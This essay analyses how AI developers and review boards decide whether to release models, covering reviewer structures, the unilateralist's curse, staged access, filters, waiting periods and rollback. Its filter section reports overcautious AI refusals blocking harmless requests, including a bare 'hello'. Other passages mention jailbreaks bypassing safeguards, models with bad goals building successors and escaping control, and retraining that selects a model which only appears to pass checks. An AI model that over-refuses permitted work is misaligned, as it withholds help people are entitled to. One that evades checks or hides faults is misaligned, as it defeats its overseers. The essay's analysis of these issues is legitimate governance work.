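Ordinary ethics boards rarely help with the wider risks of AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that, under US policy, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Many boards also decline to review studies of algorithms because the research doesn't involve people.

In 2020, Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy comments on the statement and can ask for changes. The funder makes the final decision but doesn't release the money until the process is finished.

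The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. When it asked whether a planned AI tutor would replace teachers, for example, the researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present. By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61% of the institute's projects.

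In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects replied. If the review influenced none of the other 12 projects, the figure would be about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge they don't know what the researchers would have done without the review, and that some had applied because they liked the idea of it. The survey didn't measure whether the changes made any project safer.

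Reviewers at AI conferences raise ethical concerns much later, when the research is finished. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tracked papers that were rejected or withdrawn from ICLR, another leading conference, after reviewers flagged them on ethical grounds. They found later versions of 446 papers. In 217 of these, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 (17%) had changes to the methods or procedures that the reviewers had questioned.

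The two studies measured different things, so they don't establish that early review works and late review doesn't. Stanford asked researchers whether the review had influenced them, while Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of each paper. Their sample also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. If ethics flags are as inconsistent at ICLR as they were at NeurIPS, some authors may have been right to ignore them.

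There is still a good reason to prefer early review. By the time conference reviewers read a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data and run the experiments, so changing the method means starting again. An AI company is in a similar position if its review board doesn't see a model until it is finished.

Nishi and colleagues also found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. The next conference's reviewers might never learn about the original concern, so Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose it when they resubmit. This is easier at an AI company, where the same board usually reviews the next version of a model and can check whether the developers kept their promises.

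## Several reviews in a row, several developers side by side

When a hospital reviews a study that a central board has already approved, it delays the study but may catch something the board missed. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects which mistakes it makes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy any one reviewer can approve it.

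Suppose each of n reviewers approves a certain kind of system with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the system gets through is

pⁿ in a hierarchy, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in a polyarchy.

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of harmful ones, the same rates as the test in the earlier example. Two reviewers in a row approve 81% of safe systems and 4% of harmful ones. If either can approve a system alone, the figures are 99% and 36%. A hierarchy therefore reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, and a polyarchy does the opposite.

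A committee can also set an intermediate rule, requiring at least k of its n members to approve. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the chance of approval under this rule as the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. The table applies these formulas to the earlier 1,000 systems, 20 of them harmful, with a loss of 1 for each false refusal and either 50 or 500 for each false approval.

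| Who must approve | Safe systems approved | Harmful systems approved | Loss if H = 50 | Loss if H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 298 | 2,098 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 226 | 586 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 370 | 3,610 |
| All of three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 274 | 346 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 131 | 1,067 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 48.8% | 489 | 4,881 |

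With H at 50, a majority of three is the best rule in the table, and requiring all three to agree is worse than requiring two out of two. With H at 500, unanimity among three is best. It beats refusing everything, which loses 980 and was the board's best choice when it had only one test. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, the more an organisation stands to lose from bad projects, the larger the share of a committee that should have to agree. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

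The table leaves out delay. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy is the slowest arrangement, because each reviewer waits for the one before, while committee members can work at the same time. In the example, a second review in a row reduces the loss by 72 but delays 794 safe systems. It is worthwhile only if the delay takes up less than about 9% of their useful life, or 18 days for a model that is useful for 200 days. A company that wants two reviews should usually run them at the same time.

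### Reviewers who share a blind spot

These gains depend on the reviewers making different mistakes, but reviewers at AI companies mostly read the same documents. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its chief executive both rely on the Capabilities Report, and Anthropic's board reads the Risk Report that the chief executive has already approved. If the tests behind a report missed a danger, nobody who reads it is likely to notice.

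Suppose that 10% of harmful systems have a fault that the shared tests can't detect, so every reviewer approves them. If each reviewer still approves 20% of harmful systems overall, each must approve one in nine of the others. Two reviewers in a row then approve 11.1% of harmful systems instead of 4%, three approve 10.1%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 10%.

If the reviewers' false alarms remain independent, each extra reviewer still refuses more safe systems. With H at 50, adding a second reviewer after the first only reduces the loss from 298 to 297.

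A weaker reviewer with different evidence would be more useful. If the second reviewer missed 40% of harmful systems, independently of the first, the loss would fall to 266. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, since evaluators who only check the developer's own results add much less.

A second review can also make the first one worse. Sah and Stiglitz show that reviewers who share the organisation's goals have no reason to vote against their own evidence, as long as each approves at least half of the good projects and at most half of the bad ones. But they treat the quality of that evidence as fixed. A reviewer who expects someone else to check the work may be less careful. If each reviewer lets through 30% of harmful systems instead of 20%, two in a row approve 9% instead of 4%.

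### When any developer can release

Competing AI developers form an unplanned polyarchy. If three developers can each build an equally harmful system, and each reviews its own with a 20% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten developers it is 89%. To bring the figure for three developers back down to 20%, each would have to approve only about 7% of harmful systems. At the original approval rates, 99.9% of safe systems reach the public through at least one of the three.

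Shared blind spots have the opposite effect here. With the 10% blind spot, the chance of at least one of the three developers releasing a harmful system falls from 49% to 37%, because developers that make the same mistakes also refuse more of the same systems.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the value of the step, with an error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person acts wrongly 16% of the time, and at least one person in a group of four does so about half the time.

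Every actor in this model wants what is best for everyone, so fixing the reviewers' incentives would not solve the problem. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Publishing an AI model's weights is similar, since one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it.

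Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, one of which is for people to share their data and reasoning before they decide. AI developers could do this with test results, but people often still disagree when they have the same facts, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability may be unsafe to share.

A developer who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse by asking when its own decision would matter. Suppose three developers each follow their own test, and one developer's test passes a system. Releasing the system changes the outcome only if the other two tests flagged it. In that case the chance that the system is harmful is about 22%, compared with 0.45% based on the developer's own test alone, so the developer should withhold it.

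But if all three reason like this, nobody releases anything and the loss is 980, compared with 489 when each follows its own test. So the correction has to be partial. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far each person should raise the bar if everyone does the same. If true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, each of two people on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four on an estimate above 1.

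The group can also agree to follow a law, a vote or one person's decision. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the bias. With a binding majority vote, the three developers would release 10.4% of harmful systems instead of 49%, and still release 97.2% of safe ones. American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

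A vote works only if the losing side abides by it. It may also leave out anyone whose judgment would be useful but who isn't involved, such as a company that could have built the system but decided early that it was a bad idea. National laws have a similar weakness, because the most permissive country decides for the rest.

The curse works in reverse when any one party can block a decision. If a company's board, an auditor and a government agency each had a veto and the same error rates as the reviewers above, at least one of them would block 27% of safe systems. A country could therefore subject each developer to too many vetoes even if too many developers worldwide were acting alone.

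Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own advice, that many people who acted alone turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends acting alone more strongly. For AI releases, the pressure against going ahead is probably weak at companies, which make money by releasing, and stronger in government, where officials get blamed for approvals.

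### After a rival has released

Suppose the figures from two earlier examples both hold. A rival's system will do 45 of the 50 units of damage anyway if such systems are harmful, and it already gives users 80% of the benefit if they are safe. A second release then adds either 5 units of harm or 0.2 units of benefit, so society's approval threshold is 0.2/5.2, or 3.8%.

The company still loses all its revenue, worth 1 to it, if it stays out of the market, so its threshold is 16.7% even if it cares about all the harm it adds. A system that the test has flagged has a 14% chance of being harmful, which is between the two thresholds. The company would release it, although society would be better off if it didn't.

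Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared.

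The case for the clause is that a strict safeguard does little good if attackers can use the rival's model instead, and may do harm by driving ordinary users to the less careful company. The clause also makes OpenAI admit publicly that it has lowered its standards, which is better than lowering them quietly. It might also discourage rivals from weakening their safeguards, since they would gain fewer customers by doing so if OpenAI then did the same. A shop's promise to match prices makes competitors less keen to cut theirs for the same reason.

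The objection to such a clause is that the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attacks and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both of them to justify weakening its own safeguards. Each company might sincerely find that its own change added little to the overall risk, even though together the changes added a lot.

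OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions apply, while it is losing customers to the rival. Anthropic's policy has a stronger check on the same kind of reasoning, because its board must approve a case for release that relies heavily on the risks other developers impose. OpenAI could add a similar requirement to its framework, which it began rewriting in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

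### What open weights do to a refusal

The clause seems to describe a release soon after the rewriting began. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. The model reportedly produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic's researchers bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but a published assessment by the US government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly.

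Anthropic had announced its limited release of Mythos Preview only about five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted defenders who had access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so the refusal gave them some time.

A board should count only the harm that a refusal prevents before an equivalent model appears. Suppose attackers with access to a model would do 10 units of harm a month for a year, until defences caught up. If an open-weight equivalent appears after five months, withholding the model prevents 50 units of harm rather than the full 120, plus any later harm that defenders' early repairs prevent. The board has to estimate how long rivals will take to release an equivalent, and it can easily overestimate this.

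The harm may also be smaller than feared. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence, because attackers don't usually reveal their tools and investigators may need longer than a month to identify them.

Zhipu delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay this way, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anthropic's tests suggest that the delay did not produce working safeguards. People who download a model can run it without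 the developer's screening or monitoring, so an open-weight developer has to rely much more on safeguards trained into the model.

### The race to the top

The arguments so far treat rivals' decisions as fixed, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a company can change them by its example. He describes a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and good practices attract staff whom rivals also want. When recruits join because of a particular practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

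Even a small influence could change a decision. Take the company above, with a system that has a 14% chance of being harmful, and suppose its rivals have not yet released theirs but are about to. By refusing, the company avoids the 5 units of harm it would add itself. If its refusal also makes the rivals 10 percentage points less likely to release, it avoids another 4.5 on average. The company's threshold falls from 16.7% to 9.5%, so it should withhold the system. An influence of just over 2.5 points would be enough. (A refusal could also persuade rivals to withhold safe systems, which would be a loss.)

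In October 2026, Amodei responded to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by giving examples of restraint that had set Anthropic back. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by waiting four months to make a Mythos-class model generally available. This is evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose ground to rivals for the sake of caution, but not that those rivals became more careful as a result.

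The best evidence of imitation is the spread of safety frameworks. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies had followed Anthropic's within months. Eleven have now adopted similar ones, but California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so Anthropic's example can't explain all of them. It is also easier to copy a framework than to follow another company in refusing to release a model. Anthropic later dropped the most demanding part of its framework, the promise to pause.

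Outside evaluators are a more recent example. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving them access similar to an employee's, and on 16 November OpenAI announced a similar pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But the White House Accord had called for outside audits between the two announcements, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

There is even less evidence that one company's decision to hold back a model leads others to do the same. Google at first released Gemini 4 Argon only to cyber defenders, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and Zhipu delayed releasing its weights. Both companies could have been copying Anthropic, or reacting independently to models that had become good at hacking. OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 after a request from the government.

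Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training that summer, and that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That was more than a month before Amodei's essay on pacing. A company's own accident may persuade it more than a rival's good example. When Anthropic announced its holds in November, Amodei presented them as first steps towards rules that should bind every developer, which suggests he doesn't expect example alone to be enough.

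Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that stays in front to set an example also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster. Amodei admits this tension, and thinks the leading company has the most influence but others have some too. The objection is strong against racing to stay ahead but much weaker against holding a model back, because a company that does so gives up part of its lead.

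## Alternatives to a yes-or-no decision

A board that is torn between releasing a system and refusing it can often release it with restrictions. It can limit who gets the system or which requests the system will answer. Suppose a restriction keeps a share k of the benefit if the system is safe, and lets through a share h of the harm if it isn't. A restricted release is then better than a refusal when

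p < kB / (kB + hH).

If k and h are equal, they cancel out and the threshold is the same as for a full release. Giving access to a random tenth of the public therefore makes a bad release worthwhile only if the board learns enough from it. A restriction raises the threshold only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

In the example of 1,000 systems, the board refused the 114 that its test flagged, because each had a 14% chance of being harmful. Suppose the board could instead restrict a release in a way that keeps half the benefit and lets through 5% of the harm. The highest chance of harm at which release is worthwhile would rise from 1.96% to 16.7%, so the board should give all 114 a restricted release. This gains 49 units of benefit from the 98 safe systems and loses 40 from the 16 harmful ones. The net gain of 9 units is only slightly better than refusing them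 all.

The information can be worth more than that. Suppose the restricted stage takes up a tenth of each system's useful life and exposes 15 of the 16 harmful systems without raising concerns about any safe ones. If the board then releases the other 99 in full, the net gain rises from 9 to about 44.

But restrictions also make it easier to be too cautious. Applying the same restriction permanently to the 886 systems that passed the test would prevent 190 in harm but lose 441 in benefit. An official who fears blame might still prefer it, because it counts as an approval in any tally of the board's decisions.

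### GPT-2 and release in steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company withheld the largest of the four versions because it feared people would use it to produce spam and misleading news. It published the weights of the smallest version at once, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November.

OpenAI staged this release mainly by model size, because anyone could download each version once it was out. The pauses between releases gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August. Releasing the largest version therefore seemed likely to add little harm. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse so far.

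The delay gave OpenAI less control than it had hoped. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University trained and published their own copy of the largest model, using about $50,000 of computing. After that, OpenAI's refusal to release its model could stop only people who were unwilling to use the copy.

In hindsight, nine months looks too long to delay the full release of GPT-2, which did little known harm. But OpenAI didn't know that in February 2019, and users lost little by waiting because the model had few practical uses. Today, a nine-month delay would be longer than the useful life of a frontier model.

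### Who gets access first

Anthropic released its Mythos models in stages, first to its own staff and then, in April 2026, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 other organisations. In June it gave access to about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

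The main criterion was whether an organisation builds or maintains important software. Fortune (2026) reported that partners could scan open-source code as well as their own systems, and would share what they learned with the rest of the industry. This is a good way to keep k high and h low. When a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never have access to the model.

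The benefit doesn't reach everyone. A small hospital with its own booking system gets no help with that system's flaws, and a highly skilled independent security researcher may not qualify because they don't maintain anything important. Partners also get a head start over competitors not on the list. Selecting partners by size and importance is easy to defend, but it favours organisations that already have large security teams and may need the model least.

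Trusted users also provide poor evidence about misuse. They can reveal that a model breaks things by accident or finds more flaws than expected, but they are unlikely to use it to commit a crime. Small groups also miss rare problems. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including anyone it affects, and a trial with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. The groups therefore have to grow and eventually include people the developer hasn't vetted.

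*Beware delaying public deployment*, an online essay from the summer of 2026, objects to holding back public releases while companies keep using their models internally. It argues that the most dangerous step is letting a model with bad goals build its successor, which happens inside the company. If a company delays only the public release, the gap between its internal and public models grows, and outsiders have less chance to understand what is coming and respond. The essay considers access for selected partners a poor substitute for public release, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

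The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release can speed up rival developers' research. Its argument is strongest for readers who worry mainly about AI systems escaping control. Those worried about near-term cyberattacks still have good reason to favor giving defenders access first.

### Filters and the many small refusals

Filters let a developer restrict certain requests instead of restricting who can use the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 launched with filters that sent certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These were requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and training other models on Fable 5's answers.

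After the government order that took Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic published details of which hacking-related requests it meant to block. A "dual use" request is one that could help either an attacker or a defender.

| Kind of request | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
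| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| **Benign** | Debugging, secure coding, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Much of the over-blocking is therefore deliberate. Penetration testers, who break into their clients' systems with permission, make requests in the second row every day. In the third row, Anthropic blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Because of this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

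Before Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how many more. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous, the extra over-blocking prevented very little harm and mainly helped get the model back online.

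Even an accurate filter blocks many more legitimate requests than dangerous ones when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, it stops 99 of them and about 20,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 200 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. The filter is worthwhile if a dangerous request does more than 200 times as much harm as giving a legitimate user a weaker model's answer. A request for help with a biological weapon easily could, but a request for help finding a minor software flaw probably doesn't.

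Averages also don't show how the loss is spread across users. Filters that trigger in 5% of sessions could interrupt everyone occasionally or make the model useless to one user in 20. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. Famulare wrote that the filter triggered at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". This is one user's report, but it describes a filter that came close to withholding the whole model from him.

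Programmers had similar complaints. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" in a project could trigger the switch to the older model, and people writing low-level code in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be the worst affected. "Unsafe" is an ordinary Rust keyword, so a filter that reacts to it will keep interrupting people whose work has nothing to do with hacking.

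Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, in effect approving it for most people but refusing it to biologists, who lost the most. After Anthropic retrained the filter in August, blocks fell by 85%. If the new filter still stops everything it should, at least 85% of the blocks at launch were unnecessary.

The update mostly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate research in these fields can be hard to tell apart from dangerous work, because making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the germ it protects against. But these researchers may be the people who could do the most good with the model. Counting blocked requests gives a student's homework question the same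 weight as a step towards a new drug.

One remedy is to check who is asking. Anthropic's verification programme gives life scientists access to several of its models with looser biology filters. Another is to check flagged requests twice. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Claude Opus 5 does this for hacking. A quick check runs on every request, and a second model reviews whatever the first check flags. Opus 5 falls back to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does, but Anthropic also kept hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the two checks may not be the only reason.

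Users can complain about over-blocking only if they know it is happening. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing frontier language models. After users complained, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also warned that false alarms might increase while it refined the filters. A hidden restriction is worse than a visible one of the same strength, because users may blame their own work for the bad answers, and the developer loses the reports it needs to correct the filter.

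### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period delays all use of a new system for a set time, whatever the first tests show. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that staff could misuse a model, or thieves steal it, long before its launch. Recent proposals therefore apply the wait to a company's internal use.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each new model version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's weights that changes if the weights change. For the next X days, staff could use that version only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as problems that arise when many copies work together.

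The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could keep training during the wait. Wang decided against blocking training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in method would pile up and arrive all at once. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident.

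Anthropic announced a narrower trial on 30 November 2026. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both the company's promise and the longer wait that Amodei wants written into law.

| | Wang's proposal | Anthropic's trial | Amodei's proposal for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
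| **What has to wait** | All internal use except safety testing | Research to improve future models | Research to improve future models |
| **Who could lengthen it** | Legislators | Anthropic | A government agency |

Anthropic's version lets staff use a new model during the wait for work other than developing its successor, and customers can use it without waiting. Amodei thinks even a short wait is enough to keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

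Critics calculate that the wait would slow AI very little. Häggström assumes that Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI, so six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) model how fast AI might speed up its own development. In their model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

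Both results depend on guesses about AI systems that don't exist yet, but they make it hard to defend a 14-day wait as a brake. The wait could still be useful for testing, though 14 days is short for that too. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 14-day wait contains only ten. The eight-week trial with laboratory novices would fit into a 60-day wait only if the organisers had recruited everyone in advance.

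Unlike a waiting period, a deadline limits how long reviewers can take. It reduces delay but makes false approvals more likely if reviewers rush, as some evidence on drug-review deadlines suggests. If reviewers miss the deadline, automatic approval lets harmful systems through, while keeping systems blocked leads to false refusals of safe ones.

A waiting period makes false approvals less likely if testers use the time well, but it delays every safe system. Suppose the wait also held up public releases, and each system was useful for 200 days. A 14-day wait would lose 7% of the benefit of the 882 safe systems that pass the board's first test, or about 62 units. The wait would be worthwhile if testers caught at least two of the four harmful systems that also passed. A 60-day wait would lose 265 units, more than the 200 units of harm that all four would do, so it couldn't be worthwhile even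 if testers caught every one.

A board could combine the two rules by requiring at least 14 days of testing and a decision by day 30. If the reviewers had not decided by then, the system would get a restricted release. Neither side would then gain much by stalling.

### Monitoring and rollback

CFG, a European think tank, points out that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only when people use a model in complicated real situations, so waiting longer before release won't reveal everything. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for these abilities and go back to an earlier version if they appear.

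Quick rollback can greatly raise the approval threshold. Suppose a harmful system would do 50 units of damage, spread evenly over 200 days. If the developer notices and withdraws it after four days, it does only 1 unit, and the threshold rises to 50%. The board could then release even the flagged systems. If the developer takes 40 days, the system does 10 units and the threshold is 9.1%, so the board should withhold the flagged systems. The speed of detection can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of pre-release tests.

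This works for harms that users notice within days, like GPT-4o's flattery, but not for gradual ones. It also doesn't work if a model gives someone a weapon design, because withdrawing the model doesn't erase the design. Monitoring can fail without anyone knowing, as it did during the eleven-month gap that Anthropic discovered in its filters.

Rollback needs rules about when to use it, or a minor fault could take down a useful model. In July 2026, Anthropic and its partners drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that hackers could exploit, from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find out about. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, Anthropic proposes to score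 it 0 without assessing the other factors.

Amazon's jailbreak would probably score zero if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives that result, but the principle is sound because a board should count only the harm that a release adds. The scale is also biased towards caution, because reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it.

Developers can use rollback before release too. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes that developers who see signs of bad goals in a model should find the likely cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the post says, developers should change their plans. Repeated attempts may select a model that passes the pre-release checks but still has the fault. Monitoring after release gives developers a second chance to catch problems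 that those checks missed.

None of this helps much once a developer has published a model's weights, because it cannot monitor the copies or take them back. Evidence of harm still has some value, because the developer can decide not to publish the next model, as OpenAI could have done between the versions of GPT-2. A cautious developer could also offer a model through its own servers first, see how people try to misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

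### Appeals and a public log

An appeal gives a refused system a second review by people who didn't make the first decision. Like the retest in the earlier example, it can approve safe systems that the board refused, but only if the appeal panel has better evidence than the board had.

Appeals correct mistaken refusals much more often than mistaken approvals, because developers appeal refusals but never approvals. This is useful in a government agency that tends to refuse too much, but in a company whose executives already want to launch, it adds to the pressure to approve. The company could balance this by letting safety staff or an outside auditor appeal approvals, with a short pause before launch so that an appeal can still affect the decision.

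Individual users also need a way to appeal. If a filter keeps interrupting a biologist's work, the biologist should be able to ask a person to review the case. A developer that records the results of these reviews can learn which harmless requests its filter gets wrong. Large customers can complain to an account manager, but most people have only a feedback form or a public bug report.

A public log would let outsiders track a gate's decisions and delays over time. For each system, the board could record when the review began and ended, what it decided, which conditions it set and how likely it thought serious harm was. In the earlier example of a company that reviewed 200 systems, outsiders estimated that it had refused or delayed 44% of them. A log would show that the true figure was 7.5%, and how long safe systems had waited.

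The log would still not show how many refusals were wrong, but researchers could use it to check some of them. When a rival releases a similar model, they could compare what happened with the harm the board had predicted. A company could also give a restricted release to a random sample of the borderline systems it had refused and record the results. Frontier models are too few for this, but product features and minor updates are common enough. If most of the sampled systems proved harmless, the board would have good evidence that its bar was too high.

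Outsiders would need a reason to trust the log. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody outside a company can currently confirm that the model it tested is the one people are using, or that its test record is complete. Wang's filed hashes would help with both problems. If a company had to file a hash at the start of every review, an auditor could check it against the released model, and the company couldn't quietly delete a review that went badly.

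Companies would object that a log gives away their plans. They could publish each entry after six months, when the secret would have lost most of its commercial value, and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. Companies could lower their refusal rate by submitting trivial updates, so the log should list new frontier models separately. A company could still avoid an entry by abandoning a model before its review begins.
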